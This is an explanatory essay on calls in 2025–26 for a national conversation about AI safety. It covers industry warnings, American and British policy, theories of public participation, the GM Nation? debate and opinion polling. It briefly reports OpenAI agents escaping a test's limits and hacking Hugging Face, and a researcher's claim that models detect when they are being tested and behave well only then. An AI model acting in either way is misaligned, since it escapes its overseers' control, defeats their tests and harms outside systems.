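# A national conversation about AI safety: what it means, what has been tried, and the arguments for and against

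## How AI safety became a national political question

A national conversation about AI safety is a nationwide discussion, among citizens as well as officials and experts, of how safe the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems must be. Politicians, company heads, researchers and campaigners in the United States and Britain called for something like this in 2025 and 2026. Before then, the people concerned with controlling advanced AI were mainly researchers, AI companies and a few small public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested AI models for the government since 2023. By the end of November 2026, the American president had signed an accord with AI companies, candidates in both American parties had campaigned on AI, and the British prime minister had told a parliamentary committee that humans must remain in control of the technology.

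Most people involved in these events held public office, ran an AI company or worked for one. Other citizens had a formal role only in the American midterm elections, where AI was one issue among many.

### What the terms mean

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier one spring may be ordinary by the next, so a promise or law about frontier models covers different systems as time passes. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, summarise medical papers and search computer code for security holes. Companies increasingly run these models as *agents*, which take many steps on their own, such as running programs or using websites.

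*AI safety* has a broad sense and a narrow one. Rough's *AI safety* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, uses the broad sense, which covers ways of mitigating any potential risks from AI. Rough adds that specialists still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The narrow sense, which dominated the political argument of 2026, is preventing severe harm from frontier models, whether through misuse, accident or loss of control. People who agree that AI needs to be safe may therefore mean quite different things. When British MPs and peers called for immediate action in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), their examples were sexualised deepfake images, the profiling of prisoners, and cameras that scan faces in public places without consent. These harms are already happening, and few of them require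 a frontier model.

*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can be small and temporary, as when an agent steps outside the limits of a test and staff shut it down, or severe, when people cannot get control back. Misuse is a different problem, in which the system obeys a user who wants to do harm. Keeping a model away from criminals addresses misuse but does not stop a model from departing from its instructions.

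*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems building more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. To develop a model, people write code, design experiments, run them and judge the results. If a model takes over part of that work, its successor may arrive sooner and take over a larger part, and the cycle can repeat. Whether the cycle speeds up depends on what still limits the work, which might be human review, chip supply, or experiments that cannot be hurried. By late 2026 the work was already partly automated, but nobody knew whether full recursive self-improvement would follow.

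*Pacing* means deliberately slowing or staging frontier development so that safety work can keep up. It is milder than a ban because development continues. One objection came from inside OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, a researcher with more than fifteen years in the field welcomed the industry's proposals for outside oversight but argued that pacing alone would not limit the long-term risk enough. Developers judge a model largely by how it behaves in tests. The researcher wrote that models have become so good at detecting their circumstances that developers are losing the ability to observe one when it has no sign of being watched. More time would then allow more tests, but they would be uninformative because models would behave well in them regardless of how they behave elsewhere.

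The same researcher agreed that current models need enormous amounts of data to become competent and learn only superficially after training, but denied that these weaknesses, often cited as reassurance, limit the danger much. All of this is a strong argument against pacing as the only remedy. The argument is weaker if developers use the extra time to find methods that do not depend on watching a model's behaviour, such as examining its internal workings.

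### Warnings from the industry

The case for urgency rested partly on measurements of how fast the models were improving. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks what it calls the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need, not how long the model takes, so a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds in about half its attempts at tasks that would take that person about an hour.

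On 20 November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, publicly available models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

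METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a 50% success rate is a low bar for work where failure has serious consequences. The 27-hour and one-hour figures come from different sets of tasks, so they should not be treated as points on one trend line. A long time horizon also doesn't make a model dangerous in itself. The figures matter here mostly because software work is a large part of building the next model, and METR found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation.

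In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 28 July, AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,100 of them signed. It asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development. The warning carries some weight because the signatories had inside knowledge of the systems and many of them presumably stood to lose money from a slowdown. However, the letter asked the government for technical and diplomatic work and did not ask the public to decide anything.

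On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Two days later, PBS News' *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026) reported that new warnings from within the industry had revived an old debate over whether advanced AI could escape human control and whether the companies were doing enough to prevent it. According to an Axios report of December 2026, *AI leaders beg*, Amodei's main competitors backed his call: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI.

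Rival AI companies have a reason to ask for a rule that would slow them all down, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others. Until such a rule exists, a company can support one publicly without having to slow down.

Amodei set out the idea in more detail in November, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause and instead proposes a law that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. The law would also let the government block risky training. Before a much stronger model helped to build the next one, its developer would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, compared with METR's doubling time of about 110 days. The wait would add a check to the cycle of self-improvement without stopping it. Whether two or three months is enough depends on what evaluators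 can learn in that time, and the OpenAI researcher doubted that they could learn enough.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would end up controlling the rules intended to check them.

### The White House, Congress and the voters

By then the Trump administration had made its own arrangement with the industry. On 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei's first call, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. Its commitments are voluntary, so Congress did not have to vote on it, and the companies can leave it without breaking a law. The deadlines came later, and Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside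 auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

The Accord's name is ambiguous. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI that would outperform people at nearly everything. But the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November, in *What's In A Name?*, that an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as the name for all AI, without changing the legal definition. A reader of an official American document on AI therefore cannot tell from the word alone whether it means a hypothetical machine or ordinary office software.

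Opposition to the companies had brought together Americans who agree on little else. Its two best-known figures were Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist. In October 2025 Bannon signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. In December Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres, which house the computers that run AI, and argued that it would give democracy a chance to catch up.

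The last condition required public consent before the technology could be built, whereas others had asked only for the public's views. The statement gave no test for whether the public had consented. The alliance also agreed more easily on an opponent than on a remedy. A halt to data centres would slow every use of AI, while a ban on superintelligence would leave most uses unaffected.

AI was a newly prominent issue in the US midterm elections of November 2026, as the law firm WilmerHale described in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Candidates of both parties talked about job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. None of these is AI safety in the narrow sense, and a voter could hear a good deal about AI that autumn without hearing about loss of control. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and take control in January 2027.

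*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favoured safety rules did well, but that is weak evidence of a mandate, since Democrats were winning widely for other reasons and a group's record depends on which candidates it picked. The effect on what Congress may do next is clearer. Transformer judged strong AI legislation much more likely than before, though it would still need President Trump's signature, and the law firm WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

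Chris Lehane, who heads global affairs at OpenAI, has written an essay about 2028 as "the AI election". His company has a large stake in what voters decide, so he is not a neutral forecaster. 2028 is also a long way off given how fast the technology is changing. If METR's doubling time for AI time horizons held for another two years, which it may not, those horizons would be about a hundred times longer on election day in 2028 than at the 2026 midterms.

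### Parliament and the AI minister

In Britain the argument took place in Parliament's select committees, the cross-party groups of MPs that examine the work of government. In September two of them pressed Kanishka Narayan, who had recently become Minister for Artificial Intelligence, a post whose holder attends Cabinet. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, sent Narayan a letter, published in the House of Commons' papers as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what the government made of the Hugging Face incident, whether companies had to report such incidents, and whether frontier developers' voluntary commitments were still enough.

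The second half of the letter was about a possible conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. He had taken a senior role at Anthropic and meant to keep the ARIA post. Onwurah asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to this. The worry that companies steer the debate was therefore part of the British exchanges from the start.

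Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote separately to the minister on 16 September about regulating AI. Narayan (2026) replied a week later, agreeing that the opportunities and risks of advanced AI deserved "serious scrutiny and informed public debate" but proposing no way to hold that debate. Narayan promised a careful examination of existing institutions and rules, kept "the full range of potential interventions" open, and enclosed an article he had published in the *Times*.

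On 12 October, Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to the Commons, that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. Narayan confirmed that the AI Security Institute, which had more than 100 technical specialists, was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers had held talks with the companies and the US government so that the Institute would keep its access to the most powerful models before their release. The talks included a gathering at Dumfries House in Scotland, to which the King had invited leading developers.

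Much of the rest concerned cyber defence. Officials had used AI in two pilot programmes to find and fix 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments, and Narayan extended the work. The government was also starting to plan for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. It was considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, so that organisations would identify and report near misses. The minister said the government would consider those changes with parliamentarians, technical experts, and the operators who would have to carry them out. That list is sensible for a bill about the security of power stations and hospitals, but it does not include the public debate that Narayan had welcomed three weeks before.

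The day after the statement, Byrne's committee held the first hearing of a long-term inquiry into AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) records three panels of witnesses. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond to that evidence, and the AI Security Institute and senior officials came last. Byrne said that the companies were in "disarray" over which rules were needed, and that officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when to act. A month earlier, the heads of the leading companies had backed Amodei's call to slow down, which they could do without agreeing on any particular rule.

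The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first findings, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. Its eleven members came from Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats. They began with the economic benefits, citing an estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, and argued that the country would miss these gains if people did not trust the technology. Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The AI Security Institute was not a regulator, and AI companies cooperated with it voluntarily, so it had no guarantee that they would give it access to a new model or tell it about an incident.

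The MPs identified ten gaps. Before a model's release, the state has no statutory right of access to it, no independent check on the developer's safety claims, no adequate controls on how the company trains and uses the model internally, and no power to demand proof of safety. After release, companies have no duty to report incidents, and the government cannot order them to restrict or halt a model. Safeguards are weak for irreversible releases, including those of *open-weight* models, where the developer publishes the numbers that make up the model and anyone can then keep and run a copy. The MPs also considered the rules on liability and the protection of whistleblowers inadequate. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had reached a similar view on liability in September, when it complained that the large developers were too free to pass responsibility on to the businesses that use their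 systems.

The committee proposed combining five approaches to close the gaps: specific laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention.

The remaining gap, which the committee listed first, is the one that most concerns the public. Britain has not defined which harms are acceptable or when a risk becomes too high. Specialists can estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon. Tests cannot show how small that likelihood must be before the benefits justify a release, because the answer depends on what people value and how much danger they will accept. The committee said such decisions "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", and be informed by research, innovation and academic institutions. On this view, citizens have their say through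 the MPs they elect. The committee did invite written evidence on one question, Britain's role in securing a global convention on AI safety in 2027.

### Burnham's "new conversation"

Twelve days after that report, on Monday 30 November, Andy Burnham made his first appearance as prime minister before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the select committees. Fifteen MPs attended and Burnham was the only witness. The hearing was tense because someone had attacked the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions the previous Friday. Burnham told the MPs that the speed and nature of the activity suggested an attack with AI tools. Officials had taken services offline, but payments to claimants continued, and there was no evidence so far that anyone had taken personal data. He added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber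 Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

Byrne asked about such attacks and about companies that use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". According to the Liaison Committee's official transcript, *Oral evidence* (2026), Prime Minister Burnham answered that people should see that day as "the start of a new conversation about AI". He then read from a letter that had arrived the day before.

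The government published the letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) that afternoon. Henry de Zoete, the Institute's director, and Nate Burnikell, its director of research, wrote that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the present course "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quoted their judgement that current safety methods have "significant limitations". Self (2026), in *Burnham*, a report for the website Politics.co.uk, quoted them as seeing "no reliable evidence" that these methods would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was already under way.

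That warning best explains why Burnham spoke while the evidence was still so uncertain. If proof of recursive self-improvement is likely to come late, a government that waits for it is likely to act late. The reasoning is sound, but it supports preparation more firmly than it supports any forecast, and de Zoete and Burnikell separated the two more carefully than Burnham did. The prime minister told the committee that the prospect seemed to have come "a lot closer in recent months", and spoke in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) of a world "approaching a dangerous tipping point". The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions made the subject feel immediate, but by Burnham's account it was a case of misuse, which is not evidence that AI systems were escaping human control.

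Burnham offered four principles to start the conversation:

- People must keep control of AI at every level, which includes being able to tell when a system is going wrong and to intervene.
- Developers must be open with governments and the public about risks, and must report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage those risks.
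- AI should be a force for good, with its benefits as large as possible and the most capable models out of the hands of bad actors.

They are close to what Byrne's committee had recommended, as Byrne (2026) pointed out in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. They are also so general that almost nobody would oppose them, and they leave open the committee's harder questions about who may halt a model and how much risk is too much.

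Byrne asked whether the companies would accept such principles, and complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about it. Burnham replied that the intervention had grown out of direct talks with the companies, some of which had said government needed to step in. No 10 said Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis on the Saturday, the day before the Institute's letter arrived, and would speak to Altman within days. Other leaders and the Institute had also contributed. The King had been convening discussions of the subject, and a session at the palace was due later that day.

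The four principles mention the public twice, as people who should receive information about risks and as people who should have confidence in AI. None of the principles gives citizens a part in setting the rules. Burnham argued in the No 10 statement that the future of AI "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". This is a defensible view of how a democracy settles such questions, and it is close to the view Byrne's committee took. The conversation Burnham described to the MPs was chiefly among governments, about what the prime minister called "global guardrails".

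The measures No 10 announced the same day fit that description. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The AI Security Institute will offer its expertise to other countries and publish details of proposed international standards before the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, meet in Miami. Britain takes over the G20 presidency at that meeting and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during its year in the chair.

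## What counts as a national conversation

People use "national conversation" to mean at least four different activities, so a politician can promise one and deliver another. Burnham announced a "new conversation about AI" that was to be mainly among governments.

*Open debate* is the ordinary argument in politics and the media, which nobody organises. *Measurement of opinion* means putting the same questions to a sample of people and counting the answers, usually in a survey. In a *consultation*, a government or company invites comments from anyone but keeps the decision for itself. In *deliberation*, people receive balanced information, hear opposing arguments and then form a judgement, as in a citizens' assembly.

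| Form | Who takes part | How they get in | What they learn first | Which way information flows | What the decision-maker owes in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open debate | Anyone, but politicians, companies, journalists and campaigners are the loudest | They choose themselves, and editors and platforms amplify some of them | Whatever they happen to come across | In all directions | Nothing formal, though voters may punish silence |
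| Measurement of opinion | Often one or two thousand people | A pollster picks a sample to resemble the population | Usually nothing beyond the wording of the questions | From the public to whoever commissioned the survey | Nothing |
| Consultation | Anything from a few dozen people and organisations to tens of thousands | They choose themselves | Usually the organiser's own document | Mainly from the public to the organiser | A fair reading of the responses and a published answer |
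| Deliberation | Usually a few dozen to a few hundred people | Organisers recruit them, often by lottery, to resemble the population | Balanced briefings, often with experts to question | Both ways, and among the participants | A reasoned reply to what they conclude |

The obligations in the last column are mostly customs, and none of them transfers the power to decide. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, a course on science and the public, describes the basic trade-off between the forms. Methods that collect the views of very many people tend to be imprecise, while smaller exercises often have trouble being representative.

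### Power or information

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Sherry Arnstein (1969) defined participation as citizen power and arranged it on eight rungs. She had advised the American government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. On the bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win people over or cure them of their supposed failings. The next three are informing, consultation and placation. Arnstein called these tokenism because citizens may hear, speak and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens share the decision or make it themselves only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

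Arnstein put attitude surveys, neighbourhood meetings and public hearings on the consultation rung. If officials stop there, she wrote, participation is a "window-dressing ritual". In one of her examples, poor mothers put small playgrounds at the top of their wishes in survey after survey, but most of them did not know what else was on offer. Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible.

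*A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* (Rowe and Frewer, 2005) sorts ways of involving the public mainly by the direction in which information moves. Rowe and Frewer had collected more than 100 names for these methods, many of them overlapping, and wanted to group them so that researchers could test which methods worked. In *communication*, information goes from the sponsor of the exercise to the public. In *consultation*, it goes from the public to the sponsor, with no formal dialogue. In *participation*, it goes both ways, and the exchange can change opinions on both sides. Surveys and open calls for comment both count as consultation in this scheme. The table above separates them because a pollster tries to get a sample that matches the population, while an open call attracts whoever cares enough to answer.

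The two schemes can disagree because Rowe and Frewer classify an exercise by how information flows, and Arnstein by how much power the public has. A binding referendum looks like consultation by Rowe and Frewer's definitions, since votes pass from the public to the government without formal dialogue, but it belongs near the top of Arnstein's ladder because the voters decide the matter. If a citizens' jury questions experts and argues for days but ministers ignore its report, Rowe and Frewer would call it participation, badly carried out, while Arnstein would call it tokenism.

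They also disagree about whether an exercise can be judged by its form. Rowe and Frewer said that Arnstein's ladder ranks participation only by empowerment, and argued that no mechanism is "intrinsically" fair or unfair, because that depends on how sponsors, organisers and participants use it. On their view, a clear and accurate leaflet succeeds as communication and should not be rated lower because it doesn't share power. Dean (2017), in *Beyond radicalism and resignation*, found the same split across the field. Most typologies either rank forms of participation from most to least legitimate or sort them by design without regard to the politics behind them.

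Rowe and Frewer's scheme is more useful for identifying what kind of exercise somebody is proposing. It is less useful for judging whether the exercise matters, since information can flow both ways for months without affecting any decision. Arnstein's question about who decides is better for that, though she understates what the middle rungs of her ladder, such as consultation, can achieve. She herself described a consultation in Denver where planners assumed that residents who were overcharged by local shopkeepers needed consumer education. The residents pointed out that those shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

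### Four conditions

Neither scheme settles when a discussion is national, or when it is about safety. Four conditions would do so:

- The discussion reaches people across the country, including those with no earlier interest in AI.
- It concerns how to prevent severe harm from frontier models, and somebody with the authority to decide that question has not yet done so.
- Participants can draw on the same account of the evidence, including what experts dispute, before they form a view.
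- Those who decide reply in public, saying what they accepted, what they rejected and why.

These are close to four of the nine criteria for public participation that Rowe and Frewer drew up in 2000: representativeness, early involvement, access to resources, and influence on policy. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) later applied the nine criteria. The last condition is deliberately weaker than the criterion of influence, because an elected government answers to everyone, including people who took no part, and may have good reasons to reject what it hears. Arnstein would rightly object that a reply gives citizens no assurance that anyone will heed them, but it does force ministers to give reasons that other people can then attack.

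The July 2026 letter from AI company employees was too narrow in reach to count as a national conversation. Its signatories came from one industry and addressed one government, which had no duty to answer. It contributed to open debate, where people can use a letter to raise a question for others to take up.

An election campaign reaches far more people and ends in a transfer of power. The American midterms fell short of a national conversation about AI safety because candidates talked mostly about other effects of AI, each campaign supplied its own facts, and winners could not tell which issue had decided their races. A campaign fought mainly over a particular safety law would come much closer.

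The problem with the White House Accord was its timing. The government and the companies had the power to act and were discussing safety, but the rest of the country had no part in settling the terms.

The Ashby Workshops are harder to classify. Fathom, a philanthropically funded American non-profit that takes no money from AI companies, invited policymakers, technologists, business leaders, faith communities, labour advocates and national security experts to three days of discussions and simulations. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) records some real deliberation. People who had arrived with ideas for unemployment insurance and retraining left asking what human participation in the economy is for. Participants playing American and Chinese negotiators found that they could not negotiate abroad without an agreed position at home.

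But the organisers chose the guests as leaders in their fields, and the meeting ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so outsiders received only a short selection of findings and approved quotations. One speaker on a panel of staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wanted people outside the industry to hear more about how "crazy fast" progress seems from within it. Fathom added that the political mandate for governing AI would come more slowly without that understanding. Fathom may well be right, but this approach treats the public as an audience to be informed, which Rowe and Frewer call communication.

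OpenAI's blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) raises a question about the word "democratic". It argues that society should decide how to manage frontier risks through "representative government, not by private companies acting alone". It recommends that Congress turn the common parts of three state laws, from California, New York and Illinois, into a federal framework with independent audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and override state laws on the same risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would evaluate the most capable models before release but could only recommend changes. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, and could go ahead without penalty if the Center missed its deadline.

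OpenAI's plan can fairly be called democratic governance, since elected legislators would write the rules, but it is not a plan for a national conversation. Citizens would receive published safety reports and could vote for Congress, while the details would come from "continued engagement among policymakers, industry, and technical experts". Overriding state laws would also remove state legislatures as a place to argue about these particular risks. OpenAI wrote that no single company should decide the pace of AI innovation, but under its plan each company would keep the final say over its own releases.

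### GM Nation?

In 2003, the British government attempted something much closer to the four conditions, a public debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. Shops had sold GM tomato paste in the mid-1990s without much controversy. Opposition grew after unlabelled GM soya arrived from North America and scientists argued publicly over the safety of GM potatoes. The BSE or "mad cow" crisis had meanwhile weakened trust in official assurances about food. When the government began large farm trials to see how GM crops affected wildlife, campaigners tried to destroy some of the crops.

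In 2001 the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, an official advisory body whose members came from different sides of the dispute, recommended a wide public debate on GM crops. The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, agreed in 2002 and promised a "genuine, balanced discussion". A science review and an economic study were to run alongside it. The debate's first budget was £250,000. Hagan's *UK extends GM crops debate deadline* reports that Beckett doubled the budget and allowed three more months after eleven scientific advisers helping to set up the debate attacked the government's commitment to it.

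According to Rowe and colleagues, the debate's official evaluators, it was run by an independent Steering Board with members from across the range of opinion. In November 2002 the organisers held nine workshops of 16 to 20 people, eight of them for members of the public who were not already involved in the issue. They wanted to learn how ordinary people saw the subject, so that officials and campaigners would not set all the questions.

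The main debate ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003. It began with six large meetings around the United Kingdom, which about 1,000 people attended. Councils and other big organisations hosted about 40 more, and the contractors estimated that local groups held over 600. The organisers put total attendance at around 20,000, although Coghlan (2003), in *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*, reported at least 8,000. The website had more than 24,000 visitors. People returned 36,553 questionnaires, about half on paper and half online, each with 13 questions about their attitudes.

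Anyone could go to a meeting or fill in a form, so the organisers also recruited 77 people from a broad mix of backgrounds. They met in ten small groups, spent two weeks reading about GM and keeping diaries, and then met again. The Steering Board called this part of the exercise "narrow but deep".

Just over half of the active participants, who were volunteers, did not want to see GM crops in Britain under any circumstances. The recruited groups were less certain and more willing to see benefits. They wanted further trials, firm regulation and proof of some advantage to society first, but did not reject the crops for good. Most active participants denied that GM would help developing countries, whereas the recruited groups thought it might, and were slightly more inclined to think so after two weeks.

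The Steering Board reported that people's attitudes hardened as they learned more. This was only partly true of the 77 people in the small groups, who became more worried about the risks but also more convinced of the medical benefits. Many of them had relied on second-hand accounts of research, often from organisations with an interest in the outcome. The Board presented the small groups as a check on the open meetings, but two critics, Campbell and Townsend, disputed this in a letter to *Nature*. According to the Open University course, the organisers then played down that claim and stressed what the groups showed about how opinions change.

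A survey taken just after the debate gave a better check. The polling company MORI interviewed 1,363 people chosen to match the British population. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. Opposition had been 56% in February and 46% in June. Those figures come from separate surveys, so differences between the surveys may explain some of the fall, but the figures give no sign that the country was turning against GM during the meetings. The survey also found that 81% thought the general public should be involved in decisions about GM food, but only 45% wanted to be consulted personally.

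*Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) compared this sample with the open questionnaires and found that the volunteers did not fully represent British opinion, which included a great deal of ambivalence as well as outright opposition. The paper recommended making a representative survey a standard part of any such exercise meant to measure wider opinion.

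The evaluators found that people had enjoyed the large meetings and generally thought them fair. They criticised the debate for its unclear aims, lack of time and money, unrepresentative participants and minor influence on policy. A Commons committee was harsher, and TSO's *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003) summarises its verdict that the debate was "an opportunity missed". The committee blamed the government for an "absurdly tight" deadline and complained that evidence meant to inform the debate came out too late. The first results of the farm trials, for example, appeared in October, three months after the debate ended.

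Britain also could not decide the question alone. UK Parliament's *GM Crops in the UK* (2004) explained that EU member states approved GM crops jointly, by qualified majority. Ministers in London therefore could not simply grant a permanent national ban to participants who wanted one.

The government replied on 9 March 2004, when Beckett told the Commons that the debate had found general unease and little support for growing GM crops soon (Hansard, 2004). She said the government would oppose the commercial growing of GM beet and oilseed rape under the methods used in the trials, where those crops had been worse for wildlife than conventional ones. It would accept one GM maize in principle, subject to restrictions on how farmers grew it and further monitoring of herbicide use.

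The Conservative spokesman, John Whittingdale, asked what the point of the debate had been if ministers now ignored it, and claimed it had shown that 90% of the public opposed commercial GM crops. Beckett answered that the advisers who proposed the debate had never intended "some kind of referendum". She was right about the advice, and Whittingdale had treated volunteers' answers as the country's opinion. But she gave this answer eight months after the last meeting. Many participants had suspected that ministers had already made up their minds, and the government had pledged only to take lay views into account (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006, *On evaluating the GM Nation?*). That pledge was so vague that it was almost impossible for the government to break it or to prove it had kept it.

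Bayer, the company behind the maize, soon abandoned it. CORDIS's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* quotes a statement in which the company blamed the government's conditions for an open-ended delay that made the crop "economically unviable". The recruited groups had wanted delay and firm regulation, and for this crop they got both, but Rowe and colleagues found no clear sign that the debate had shaped the policy.

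## What opinion surveys show and cannot show

Most evidence about public opinion on AI safety comes from surveys in which the pollster chooses whom to interview, like the one MORI ran after the GM debate. The most careful pollsters use a *probability panel*, which they build by picking addresses at random and inviting the people who live there. Someone with no interest in AI is then as likely to be invited as an enthusiast. Other pollsters recruit volunteers online and adjust the results to match the population on traits such as age, sex and education.

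### Speed and regulation

One of the strongest surveys of 2026 came from AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. It interviewed 2,140 American adults from a probability panel between 24 and 28 September, about two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown and just before companies signed the White House Accord. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Other pollsters asked much the same question earlier in the year. The table compares the AP-NORC figures, taken from *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), with those from Fox News (*Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*), Pew Research Center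 (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026) and YouGov.

| Pollster | Interviews in 2026 | Who answered | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | Registered voters | About 60% | About 30% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | Adults | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | 25–27 July | Adults | 63% | 24% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, from Ortutay and Sanders | 24–28 September | Adults | 64% | 27% | 8% |

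The share of people who thought AI was moving too fast rose by only one point in the seven months between Pew's interviews and AP-NORC's. At the rate METR reported in November 2026, one doubling about every 3.6 months, time horizons would have doubled almost twice in that period. People answering this question are probably expressing a general unease rather than judging how quickly the models are improving.

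AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be for the government. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, which is the closest these surveys come to asking about loss of control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents could rate every goal as highly important, but only about half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China.

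AI regulation has wide support in the United States. In an October poll of 2,980 Americans by the University of Southern California, 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate the technology (Millman, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). That view was held by 86% of Democrats, 68% of Republicans and 73% of people who use AI every day.

British opinion leans the same way. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, surveyed 3,513 people across the United Kingdom in late 2024 for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). They found that 72% would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulations, up from 62% two years earlier. They also found that 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. Byrne's committee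 later found that the British government did not have the power to halt a dangerous model. Most of the survey, however, dealt with existing uses of AI, such as facial recognition and assessing loan applications, and not with frontier models.

People who want more regulation are not necessarily hostile to AI. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 52% thought AI did equal amounts of harm and good, 39% thought it did more harm than good, and 9% thought it did more good. The 39% was up from 31% in 2025 but about the same as in 2023. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June, 60% were uncomfortable with AI being part of medical tasks such as diagnosis and treatment (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, 2026). People were more open to AI translating for patients or doing administrative work, and they generally wanted a human to review what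 it did.

In August 2026, the AI developer Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff and only 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

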